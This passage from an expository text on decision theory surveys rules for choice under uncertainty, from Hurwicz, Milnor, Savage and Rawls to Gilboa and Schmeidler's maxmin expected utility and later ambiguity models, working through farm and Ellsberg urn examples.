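Leonid Hurwicz, later a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed another rule in 1951, in a three-page note for the Cowles Commission. *Hurwicz's rule* gives each act the score

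α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff),

where α, the optimism index, is a number between 0 and 1. A scores 10α and B scores 3 + 3α, so the farmer sows A if α is above 3/7 and B if it is below. C always ties with A. With α at 0 the rule is maximin.

In Arrow's example, any α above 0.01 selects the risky act. But that act gets the same score whether it pays 100 in ninety-nine states out of a hundred or in just one, because Hurwicz's rule uses only the best and worst payoffs, where maximin uses only the worst. The rule also does not use evidence about how likely the states are, so two unlikely states can determine the choice, rather than one as under maximin.

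The *equal-probability rule*, usually credited to Laplace, does count every payoff. It favours A over B, as before, and C ties with A. The weight it gives an unlikely state still depends on how the farmer divides the years into states. A record showing that only one year in ten is dry makes no difference unless the farmer uses it to update the equal odds.

Hodges and Lehmann suggested a compromise in 1952. The statistician first decides how far a decision function's maximum risk may exceed the minimax level. The *restricted Bayes rule* is the decision function within that limit that has the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from previous experience.

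The farmer can guarantee an expected 4.62 by randomising between A and B. Suppose the farmer guesses that the chance of a dry year is 0.3 and will accept a guarantee of only 3. The best choice is to sow A with probability 1/2. This gives an expected 3 in a dry year and 6.5 in a wet one, which averages 5.45 if the guess is right. Even if the guess is wrong, the farmer still expects at least 3.

 

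Hodges and Lehmann's proposal answers more of the complaints than any other rival, because it uses the guess to take account of both the evidence and all the payoffs. The limit on the greatest risk still depends on the worst state, so an unlikely disaster can rule out an otherwise excellent act. The farmer also has to choose the limit, because the proposal doesn't specify its size.

### Milnor's conditions

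Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation memorandum that reached print in 1954, compared the rules by the general conditions they satisfy. Maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and the equal-probability rule share six of his ten conditions. They rank all the acts in a table (ordering), disregard the labels on acts and states (symmetry), and prefer an act that pays more in every state (strong domination). Small changes in payoffs don't cause jumps (continuity), and the zero and unit of the utility scale don't matter (linearity). Adding an act also leaves the old ranking alone if the new act doesn't beat all the old ones in any state. The rules differ on the other four:

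| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz (α above 0) | Equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: adding any act leaves the order of the old ones alone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Column linearity: adding the same amount to every act in one state changes nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Column duplication: splitting a state into two with the same payoffs changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
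| Convexity: an even mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Crop C is a counterexample to row adjunction, and splitting dry years into droughts and ordinary dry years gives a counterexample to column duplication. Maximin violates column linearity. If the government pays every farmer 10 in a dry year, A becomes (10, 10) and B becomes (16, 3), and a farmer who follows maximin switches from B to A, although the grant is the same for both crops.

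No rule can meet all ten conditions. Suppose one did. Row adjunction lets us compare acts two at a time, so we can compare (0, 0, 100) with (100, 100, 0), where each number is the payoff in one of three states. The first two states have identical payoffs, so column duplication lets us merge them, which leaves (0, 100) and (100, 0). These are equally good by symmetry. Relabelling the states turns (100, 100, 0) into (0, 100, 100), so (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 100) are also equally good. Column linearity lets us subtract 100 from both in the last state, so (0, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 100, 0), and adding 100 in the middle state makes no difference. The same argument applies to the other states, so (100, 100, 100) is no better than (0, 0, 0), which contradicts strong domination.

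Pettigrew, in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), uses the first half of the argument in a simplified proof of a theorem by Hurwicz. If preferences are transitive, respect weak dominance, and don't depend on how the states are labelled or divided, then only the best and worst payoffs of an act can matter. This bears on the charge of pessimism, because anyone who accepts these conditions as a description of complete ignorance can't also complain that the rule ignores the payoffs in between. The conditions also conflict with the principle that an act is better if it pays more in some state and no less in any other. That principle ranks (0, 100, 100) above (0, 0, 100), although the two acts have the same best and worst payoffs.

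One could weaken transitivity instead, but Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, find that only three rules then satisfy a similar list of conditions. The other option is to question the assumption of ignorance. Discussing a related impossibility result by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, Schwarz points out that symmetry between states would be absurd for anyone who had probabilities for them.

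### Savage's axioms

Savage adopted that solution in his 1954 book. He set down seven postulates about preferences between acts, without assuming any probabilities. The first requires a complete and transitive ranking of acts. The second formalises the *sure-thing principle*. Savage's example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. In the formal version, a preference between two acts can't depend on their outcomes in states where both acts have the same outcome.

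Maximin violates this. Suppose there is a third kind of year, with hail, in which A and B both pay 0. The farmer had preferred B, but the worst payoff for each crop is now 0, so maximin ranks them equal. Hail doesn't change the minimax regret ranking, because both crops have zero regret in a hail year. But minimax regret fails the requirement of a single ranking, because the order of A and B depends on whether C is for sale.

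Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for every event. A person's choices between bets reveal these probabilities. If someone can win a dollar by naming a good egg and picks the brown one over the white one, they consider the brown egg more likely to be good.

Expected utility resolves all three complaints, because it weights every payoff by its probability and evidence changes the probabilities. But the postulates don't determine what the probabilities should be. Two farmers with different priors can sow different crops and both be consistent. Savage admitted that his own judgments of probability were often vague, and in 1954 he still saw a use for minimax in such cases, when the greatest regret was small. By 1961 he called the minimax theory "an acknowledged failure". In the same year Daniel Ellsberg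 published choices between urns that many people make and that violate the sure-thing principle, as Hill (2018) explains in *Decision under Uncertainty*.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

The dispute reached moral philosophy through John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. The economist John Harsanyi had started from much the same question in the 1950s. Gajdos and Kandil trace both theories to the idea that not knowing one's own position ensures impartiality, and note that William Vickrey had the same idea independently in 1945.

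Harsanyi gave each person's position the same probability, which leads to choosing the society with the highest average utility. The equal-probability rule is easier to justify here than in the farm example, because it is easier to count people than to decide how many kinds of weather there are. Rawls thought that the choosers had no basis for assigning probabilities and should use maximin, and he concluded that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off.

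In 1975 Harsanyi attacked maximin as a guide to both life and ethics. In one of his examples, you have a dull, badly paid job in New York and can get a much better one in Chicago, but only by flying there. Under maximin you should stay, because the plane might crash. By the same reasoning you could never cross a street. In one of his ethical examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months at most. Giving priority to the worse off means treating the patient with cancer, which Harsanyi considered plainly wrong.

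Rawls had never recommended maximin for everyday choices. He wrote in 1971 that it is not a suitable guide in general, and named three circumstances that favour it: the chooser has reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the alternatives might bring. Harsanyi's flight example meets only the third condition, because we know crashes are rare and the better job matters a great deal. In 1974 Rawls added that his principle was for the basic institutions of a society, not for a doctor's treatment of patients. That is a fair answer to Harsanyi's examples, but it doesn't explain why a principle that fails for medical treatment should be right for basic institutions.

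Two of Rawls's circumstances also have less force once payoffs are in utilities. If 3 sacks of grain are enough to live on and 10 are hardly better, the utility of 10 sacks is only slightly above that of 3, and a farmer who maximises expected utility will already be cautious. Rawls measured advantage in goods such as income and opportunity, where the small benefit of having more than enough is a separate consideration. Utilities already account for it, and for how bad an unacceptable outcome would be. The only separate reason left for maximin is distrust of the probabilities, which applies fully to someone with no idea of the odds and hardly at all to an airline passenger.

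## Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin expected utility, 1961–1989

Most people are between these two extremes. They know something about the odds, but not enough to settle on one probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a choice of this kind in which many careful people violate Savage's axioms.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is a colour you bet on. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg gave people two choices. The first was between betting on red and betting on black, and the second was between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

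People very often chose red the first time and "black or yellow" the second time, the two bets with known chances of winning (1/3 and 2/3). No single prior fits both choices. If black has probability λ, yellow has probability 2/3 − λ. Choosing red over black requires λ to be less than 1/3. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − λ, so choosing "black or yellow" over it requires λ to be more than 1/3. The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only in what the bets pay if the ball is yellow, and within each choice both bets pay the same in that case.

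The rules from the 1950s don't explain the pattern either. Every bet pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank them all equal. Minimax regret ranks the bets in each pair equal, because each has a greatest regret of $100.

Maxmin expected utility (MEU) does explain it. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility of a bet is its probability of winning. The table gives the lowest value of this probability over four sets of priors:

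| Bet | λ = 1/3 only | λ from 1/6 to 1/2 | λ from 0 to 2/3 | Every distribution over the colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Black | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The two middle columns produce the common pattern, as would any range of λ that extends below and above 1/3. The rule evaluates the two bets with different priors, because the bet on black does worst when λ is low and the bet on "red or yellow" does worst when λ is high.

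The two choices don't show how wide someone's range is, but another of Ellsberg's observations does. He wrote that many people still prefer red to yellow after one red ball is removed, but switch at some point as the odds on red get worse. Someone who used the full range would never switch while any red balls remained, because the lowest probability of yellow would still be 0. A narrower range therefore describes these people better.

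Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting hypothetical questions to colleagues and letting them reconsider their answers. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's axioms, while Jacob Marschak violated them "with gusto". Savage himself violated them and stood by his choices, and Ellsberg admitted that he had been "reluctant to try him again". A sample like this can't establish how common such violations are, though Hill notes that later experiments confirmed the tendency. But Ellsberg mainly wanted to know whether reasonable people would stand by their choices once they understood the conflict with the axioms, and decision theorists were well placed to answer that.

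### Earlier rules for sets of priors

Several people had already proposed rules of this kind. In a second note from 1951, Hurwicz assumed that the true distribution belongs to a known set, and scored each act by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected payoffs over that set. When all the weight is on the lowest, this rule is MEU. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin defended a similar rule in 1982.

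Ellsberg's own rule also gave some weight to a best guess. It scores an act by

ρ × (expected utility under the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility over the set),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the guess. This is equivalent to MEU over a smaller set, in which every prior has moved a fraction ρ of the way towards the best guess. If the guess is that black and yellow are equally likely and ρ is 1/2, the range from 0 to 2/3 shrinks to the range from 1/6 to 1/2. Ellsberg called this attitude "conservatism, not pessimism", because the person doesn't expect the worst but only gives it more weight than the best guess would.

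Schmeidler took a different approach in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), first drafted in 1982. He kept a single number for each event but no longer required the numbers for mutually exclusive events to sum to the number for their union. Black and yellow could each have 1/6 while "black or yellow" had 2/3. To evaluate an act, he used the Choquet integral, which starts from the act's worst payoff and adds each improvement, multiplied by the number for the event that the act pays at least that much.

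In many cases this is equivalent to MEU. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain that the two rules agree if v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B, and the set of priors consists of every prior that gives each event A a probability of at least v(A). But a set of priors can include information that v leaves out. Suppose an urn contains only red, black and yellow balls, and you know that it has as many black balls as yellow ones and that between a quarter and a half of the balls are red. A bet that wins $1 on black and loses $1 on yellow then has an expected payoff of zero under every prior in your set. If you recorded only the lowest probability of each event, you would lose the information that black and yellow are equally likely. A prior of 3/8 for red, 1/4 for black and 3/8 for yellow would be consistent with all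 those lowest probabilities, and under it the bet loses 12.5 cents on average.

### The six axioms

In a 1986 working paper, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler identified which preferences commit a person to taking the minimum expected utility over a set of priors. These conditions were missing from the earlier proposals.

Gilboa and Schmeidler used a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which an act pays out in lottery tickets. The state of nature determines which ticket the person gets, and then a chance device with known odds determines the prize. An act f assigns a lottery f(s) to every state s. A *constant act* gives the same lottery in every state, for example a ticket with a 30 per cent chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball.

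When the outcomes of acts are lotteries, two acts can be mixed to form another. In state s, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives the lottery f(s) with probability α and g(s) with probability 1 − α. Suppose someone draws a ball and then tosses a coin, paying out the bet on black if the coin lands heads and the bet on yellow if it lands tails. This mixture has a 50 per cent chance of winning if the ball is black or yellow, and no chance if it is red.

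The axioms are about one person's preferences. Write f ≽ g if the person considers f at least as good as g, f ≻ g if they consider it better, and f ~ g if they consider the two equally good. Four of the axioms are standard:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h | Someone who prefers red to a 30 per cent ticket, and the ticket to black, prefers red to black |
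| Continuity | No act is infinitely better or worse than another | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 | Some ticket with less than a certain chance of $100 is better than the bet on red, and some ticket with more than a zero chance is worse |
| Monotonicity | An act is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good in every state | If f(s) ≽ g(s) for every s, then f ≽ g | "Black or yellow" is at least as good as black |
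| Non-degeneracy | Some act is better than some other act | f ≻ g for some f and g | A sure $100 is better than nothing |

Weak order is the most demanding of these, since someone who knows very little about the urn might say they can't compare red with black at all. Hill describes a rival theory that allows for this, in which one act is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. This theory keeps the sure-thing principle but leaves some choices undecided.

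The fifth axiom, *certainty-independence*, was new. It states that mixing two acts with the same constant act doesn't change which one is better. For all acts f and g, every constant act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h.

Suppose you prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. Someone changes both bets so that, after the draw, a coin toss decides whether you get your bet or a ticket with a 30 per cent chance of winning. You should still prefer the changed bet on red.

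The usual independence axiom, which expected utility requires, imposes the same condition for any act h. Ellsberg's urn is a counterexample. Mixing each of the bets on red and black equally with the bet on yellow produces bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", each with half the usual chance of winning. Most people then prefer the second, because yellow is a *hedge* for black. If the urn has fewer black balls, it has more yellow ones. A constant act can't hedge anything, since it is worth the same in every state.

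*Uncertainty aversion*, the sixth axiom, states that hedging never hurts:

if f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f, for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, and thinks that λ could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Each bet then has a lowest expected utility of 0. An equal mixture of the two bets wins with probability 1/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow balls, so its lowest expected utility is 1/3.

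### The theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy the five axioms other than non-degeneracy if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed, convex set C of priors such that

f ≽ g if and only if min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

Here E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the prior P, and the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its prizes. The theorem covers acts that yield finitely many different lotteries, and an extension in the same article covers bounded acts that yield infinitely many. The priors need only be finitely additive, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events occurs must equal the sum of their probabilities, but this need not hold for infinitely many events.

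The utility function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. If non-degeneracy also holds, then C is unique too. (Someone who is indifferent between all acts fits any set of priors.)

*Convex* means that C contains every mixture of its members, and *closed* means that it includes its boundary. The theorem needs both conditions to make C unique, because adding mixtures or boundary points never changes the minimum. If you know that the sixty balls are all black or all yellow, you have only two priors, λ = 2/3 and λ = 0. But you rank every act as you would if you thought any proportion possible, so C is the full range from 0 to 2/3 in both cases.

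In principle, an observer could work out C from a person's choices. Suppose someone considers the bet on black exactly as good as a ticket with a known 1/6 chance of winning, and the bet on "red or yellow" exactly as good as a ticket with a 1/2 chance. Then the lowest probability of black in C is 1/6 and the highest is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. It is a separate question whether C reflects what the person believes or how much they dislike uncertainty.

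### Why the axioms lead to a minimum

The proof begins with constant acts. For these, certainty-independence is the same as ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on choice with known odds supplies the utility function u.

The next step is to assign a value to every other act. By monotonicity, an act is no better than its best lottery and no worse than its worst, so by continuity some mixture of those two lotteries is exactly as good as the act. The act's value is the utility of that mixture. Monotonicity also ensures that this value depends only on the act's utility in each state, so we can treat an act as a list a of utilities, one for each state, and write I(a) for its value.

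The axioms give I four properties:

- If a is at least as high as b in every state, then I(a) ≥ I(b), by monotonicity.
- Adding a constant c in every state adds c to the value, so I(a + c) = I(a) + c, by certainty-independence.
- Multiplying every utility by a positive number k multiplies the value by k, again by certainty-independence.
- The value of an even mixture is at least the average of the two values, so I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b).

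The last property makes I *concave*. When I(a) = I(b), it is the uncertainty aversion axiom. When I(a) > I(b), Gilboa and Schmeidler add the difference to b in every state so that the two acts have equal values, apply the axiom, and then subtract what they added.

A graph of the farmer's payoffs shows how a concave function becomes a minimum over priors. The horizontal axis is the payoff in a dry year, and the vertical axis is the payoff in a wet year. If the farmer considers any probability of a dry year between 0.2 and 0.4 possible, crop B, at (6, 3), has a value of 3.6. The acts with that value form a bent line with its corner at (3.6, 3.6), where the payoff is the same in both kinds of year. B is on the lower right part of this line, where 0.2 × (dry payoff) + 0.8 × (wet payoff) = 3.6. If we extend this part in both directions, every act at least as good as B is on or above it. Its slope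 corresponds to a probability of 0.2 for a dry year, which is the prior the rule uses for B. Crop A, at (0, 10), pays more in a wet year, so the line through it corresponds to a probability of 0.4.

With more states, a flat surface called a *hyperplane* takes the place of the line. By a standard theorem, a hyperplane can separate two convex sets that have interior points and don't overlap. For an act b with a positive value I(b), the first set contains all acts with a value above 1. The second contains all acts that are no higher in any state than the constant 1, all acts that are no higher in any state than b/I(b), and all mixtures of these. Nothing in the second set has a value above 1, so the two sets don't overlap.

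The hyperplane between them assigns a weight to every state. The weights are never negative, because lowering an act's utility in some state can't take it out of the second set. They add up to 1, because the hyperplane passes through the constant act 1. They are therefore a prior, P_b. Under P_b, every act a has an expected utility of at least I(a), and b has an expected utility of exactly I(b). Let C be the smallest closed convex set that contains all these priors. The lowest expected utility of any act over C is then its value. (For acts whose value isn't positive, one adds a constant first.)

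The same theorem shows that C is unique. If two different sets produced the same ranking, a hyperplane could separate some prior in one from all of the other. Some act would then have different values under the two sets, which is impossible because the constant act ranked equal to it fixes its value.

### From the worst state to the worst prior

MEU takes the worst case over priors, rather than over states as Wald did. If C contains every distribution, it includes those that put all the probability on a single state. The minimum expected utility is then the lowest payoff, because no average can be lower, and MEU reduces to Wald's rule. If C contains only one prior, MEU reduces to expected utility. The outer columns of the urn table show these two cases.

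Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote that if C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms imply Wald's minimax criterion (the one for losses, not Savage's for regrets). This was a better argument for the rule than any Wald had given, since he had said little more than that it seemed reasonable. But the set means something different in the two theories, because Wald's is given as part of the statistical problem, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's is derived from the person's preferences. Their axioms don't determine which set a person should have.

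This also gets round Milnor's impossibility result, because MEU drops his symmetry condition whenever the set of priors treats the states differently.

Most of the criticism of maximin as too pessimistic therefore doesn't apply to MEU. If a farmer thinks the probability of a dry year could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, raising A's wet-year payoff from 10 to 10,000 raises A's value from 6 to 6,000 under MEU but leaves it unchanged under maximin. MEU can also use evidence that comes without error rates. Savage's readers could have put the probability that petrol engines would be obsolete by 1970 at no more than 5 per cent, and betting against it would then have been the better choice under MEU.

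The rule is still pessimistic about priors. A prior is either in the set C or not, and the worst one in C determines the value of an act, however far-fetched that prior is. Hill reports a common objection that this is far too cautious. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in a completely unknown proportion. If C includes every proportion, a bet on black has a lowest expected utility of 0, so the rule has you prefer to bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones. You could avoid this result by admitting only probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, but nothing you know about the urn rules out the rest.

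Ellsberg pointed out another drawback. His rule, like MEU, favours acts with well-understood odds, which are often existing practices. Even if a new method has a better expected result on the best estimate, the rule can rank it below the old one merely because nobody has tried it.

### For and against uncertainty aversion

Uncertainty aversion forbids preferring either of two equally good acts to a mixture of them. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies the axiom, because with a single prior the mixture is exactly as good as either act. The axiom therefore doesn't require anyone to choose as most people do with Ellsberg's urn, but the minority who bet on black and then on "red or yellow" violate it.

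The argument for allowing aversion to uncertainty begins with the difficulty of choosing one prior. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) imagine a couple, John and Lisa, considering insurance against heart disease. Five online calculators put John's risk over the next ten years at between 25 and 53 per cent, and Lisa's at between 11 and 27 per cent. Savage's axioms require each risk to have a probability but don't determine which one. Gilboa and Marinacci ask whether it is rational to base an important decision on an arbitrarily chosen number. This is a good reason not to insist on a single prior, but it doesn't favour the minimum expected utility over other ways of using a set of priors, such as Hurwicz's weighted average of the highest and lowest expected utilities.

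Ellsberg had an imaginary defender of Savage raise the obvious objection that a person's best estimate already takes the bad possibilities into account, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. His cautious person replies that they would trust the estimate if the bet were for pennies, but when the stakes are high they also want to know how much they could reasonably expect to lose. This reply is sensible if the person has little confidence in the estimate, but weaker if the estimate already reflects that lack of confidence, as a Bayesian would say it should.

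Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, gave a sharper objection in 1961, using two packages of bets. With the first, you get the bet on red if a tossed coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. With the second, you get the bet on black for heads and the bet on "red or yellow" for tails. Someone with the common preferences prefers the bet from the first package whichever way the coin lands. But each package has exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball, so there is no reason to prefer either.

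MEU values both packages at 1/2. The two bets in the second package hedge each other, so together they are worth more than the average of their separate values. This reasoning holds if the coin toss comes after the draw, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework. If the toss comes first, the hedge disappears once the coin lands. The owner of the second package then holds a single bet and would pay to exchange it for the corresponding bet in the first, although they considered the packages equally good before the toss. The axiom therefore depends on the order of events more than it seems to. Epstein (1999) notes that Schmeidler defined uncertainty aversion for acts that pay out in lotteries, although economists have widely applied the definition to acts that don't.

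A coin can also remove the uncertainty. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and you may choose which colour to bet on. If you toss a coin to choose, you win with probability 1/2 whatever is in the urn. Ellsberg had prevented this by not letting people choose the colour. Gilboa and Marinacci mention the coin, and also the argument that a person with the same information about both colours should consider them equally likely. But they call the elegance of the urn experiments misleading, because this kind of symmetry is so tempting with urns. John can't use symmetry to work out where his risk lies between 25 and 53 per cent, and he can't toss a coin to choose which side to take when an insurance policy pays only if he falls ill.

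The clearest evidence against making the axiom a requirement of rationality is a case in which many people like uncertainty. Hill notes that if the balls come in ten colours instead of two, people tend to bet on the unknown urn. In the known urn, which has equal numbers of each colour, a bet on one colour wins with probability 0.1. In the unknown urn, the probability could be as much as 0.1 lower or 0.9 higher. An equal mixture of bets on all ten colours in the unknown urn also wins with probability exactly 0.1, so if you like each colour equally, you violate the axiom by preferring a bet on any one of them to a bet on the known urn. It is hard to see what mistake that preference involves. It is consistent with Hurwicz's generalised rule, which gives some weight to the highest expected utility as well as the lowest.

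## Whether the set of priors records belief or attitude, 1989 onwards

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives a set of priors from a person's choices. But those choices depend on both what the person knows and how cautious they are, and the theorem doesn't separate the two.

Suppose an urn holds 80 balls, all black or white, with at least 20 of each colour. The chance of drawing black is between 1/4 and 3/4. Winning a bet on the draw has a utility of 1 and losing has 0. Ann considers a bet on either colour as good as a ticket with a known 1/4 chance of winning. Bob has the same information but values each bet at 3/8. If both follow maxmin expected utility (MEU), Ann's set of probabilities for black runs from 1/4 to 3/4, and Bob's runs from 3/8 to 5/8.

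Bob may think that people who fill urns avoid lopsided mixtures. Or he may take every mixture as seriously as Ann does but mind the uncertainty less. Carol has seen 60 of the balls, 30 of each colour, so she knows that the urn has between 30 and 50 black balls. She assumes the worst and values each bet at 3/8. Her set of priors is the same as Bob's, although she has more information and may be just as cautious as Ann.

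Hill sets out a standard way economists compare people's aversion to uncertainty. Ann is at least as averse as Bob if, whenever she accepts an uncertain act over a sure amount, he does too. When both follow MEU and have the same utility function, this holds exactly when Bob's set of priors lies inside Ann's. By this definition Ann is also more averse than Carol, even if Carol's set is smaller only because she has seen more balls drawn.

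Whether the set of priors records belief or attitude matters when one group supplies the facts and another makes the decision. Hill's example is climate policy, where scientists supply the factual judgments and society supplies the values. If the scientists report a wide set of probabilities, the evidence may be poor or the scientists may be cautious. A government that then prepares for the worst case in the set could be adding its own caution to theirs.

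### The set as what the evidence leaves open

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed the rival theory, which ranks one act above another only if it is better under every prior. The theory involves no pessimism. Under it, someone with Ann's information prefers the bet on black to a ticket with a 20 per cent chance of winning, and prefers an 80 per cent ticket to the bet. If the ticket's chance is between 25 and 75 per cent, they have no preference, because their information doesn't determine which is better. They might keep what they already have, put off the choice or pick at random.

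Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues combined this theory with MEU in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2009, published in *Econometrica* in 2010). They gave the decision maker two preference relations. A preference is *objectively rational* if she could persuade any reasonable person to accept it, given her utilities, and *subjectively rational* if nobody could persuade her that it is wrong. They compare the difference to that between criminal and civil law. A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court must find for one side even when the case is close.

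Write f ≽* g if the objective relation ranks f at least as high as g, and f ≽ g if the subjective one does. The objective relation satisfies the full independence axiom but can leave uncertain acts unranked. The subjective relation ranks every pair of acts but satisfies only certainty-independence. Two axioms link them:

- *Consistency*: if f ≽* g, then f ≽ g.
- *Caution*: if f is a constant act and g ≽* f does not hold, then f ≽ g.

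Together with standard conditions on each relation, these axioms hold if and only if there are a single utility function u and a single closed convex set C of priors such that

f ≽* g if and only if E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in C,

and the subjective relation follows MEU over the same set C.

The urn example shows where the minimum comes from. Ann can prove that the bet on black is at least as good as any ticket with a chance of 1/4 or less, so Consistency requires her to rank it at least as high. She can't prove this for a ticket with a higher chance, because there may be only 20 black balls. Caution therefore requires her to rank that ticket at least as high as the bet. Together, these rankings make the bet as good as the 1/4 ticket. Uncertainty aversion follows from the other axioms, so nobody has to assume it.

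This is a good case for treating the set as belief. Argument and evidence determine the set, and caution settles only the comparisons they leave open. If Bob can't justify excluding the lopsided mixtures, his choices violate Caution, because he prefers the bet on black to a 30 per cent ticket but can't defend that preference.

But Caution is a very strong axiom, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the evidence rules out no probabilities, and an act has a utility of 1 in every state except one, where it has a utility of −0.001. A decision maker who follows Caution prefers a sure 0 to this act. This is Wald's maximin again, and Arrow's objection to it applies in full. Without Caution, an MEU decision maker can choose using a smaller set of priors than the one the evidence supports. Gilboa and colleagues also accept that the set in the 1989 theorem need not match any set of probabilities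 given to the decision maker.

Bewley's theory doesn't fully separate belief from caution either. Hill notes that the comparison of Ann and Bob has a counterpart for the unanimity rule. A cautious person may demand more evidence before excluding a prior, and so end up with a larger set.

### Caution as a taste

Ann and Bob could also agree completely about the urn but differ in how much they dislike not knowing the odds. A theory that describes them this way needs separate components for information and caution, and economists have proposed several such theories.

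The simplest such rule is Hurwicz's *weighted rule* from 1951, which averages an act's lowest and highest expected utility, with weight w on the lowest. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci generalized it in 2004 by letting w vary from act to act. They also defined one act as unambiguously at least as good as another if it remains at least as good whenever both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third act. They derived a set of priors from these comparisons, and for someone who follows MEU, this is the MEU set.

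In 2008, Thibault Gajdos and co-authors took the information as given. In their model, the decision maker starts with the set of priors that the information allows and moves every prior towards a central one. A parameter β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original distance that remains. The set is unchanged when β is 1 and shrinks to the central prior when β is 0. The decision maker then applies MEU to the resulting set.

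The *smooth model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, doesn't use a minimum. The decision maker has a probability distribution μ over the possible priors and scores an act by

the average, weighted by μ, of φ(E_P[u(f)]).

The function φ represents the attitude to uncertainty. If its graph is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If the graph flattens as it rises, a fall in expected utility under one prior lowers the score by more than an equal rise under another prior raises it.

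The table shows the value of the bet on black under each rule when the probability of black is between 1/4 and 3/4. The smooth model's value assumes the decision maker thinks the urn has either 20 or 60 black balls, with equal probability. The last step converts the average of φ back into ordinary utility.

| Rule | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MEU | lowest value between 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.25 |
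| Weighted, w = 3/4 | 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 | 0.375 |
| Shrunken set, β = 1/2, centre 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 | 0.375 |
| Smooth, φ(x) = √x | (½√0.25 + ½√0.75)² | 0.467 |
| Smooth, φ(x) = −1/x | 1 / (½ × 4 + ½ × 4/3) | 0.375 |

Three of these rules give Bob's value of 3/8, and none of them requires him to have information that Ann lacks. This approach is appealing because it would restore the division of labour in Hill's climate example. Scientists could report a range or a distribution, and a government could choose w, β or φ. Better evidence would change the report but not the government's attitude.

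However, the smooth model requires a decision maker who can't name a probability for black to assign one to each of the urn's 41 possible mixtures. Hill mentions a further criticism, that the model uses an attitude, φ, to explain behaviour that seems to come from a lack of evidence.

The shrinking model needs a central prior, and *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) argues that no prior is neutral in the way the model requires. When the farmer has no information about the weather, the central prior gives every state the same probability. If β is 0.1 and there is one kind of dry year, the farmer's probabilities for a dry year run from 0.45 to 0.55, and crop A has the higher minimum, 4.5 against 4.35 for crop B. If the farmer counts droughts and ordinary dry years separately, the range is 0.6 to 0.7, and B has the higher minimum, 4.8 against 3. The central prior, and therefore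 the choice of crop, depends on how the farmer divides the states, which is the old problem with equal odds.

### The minimum as a redescription

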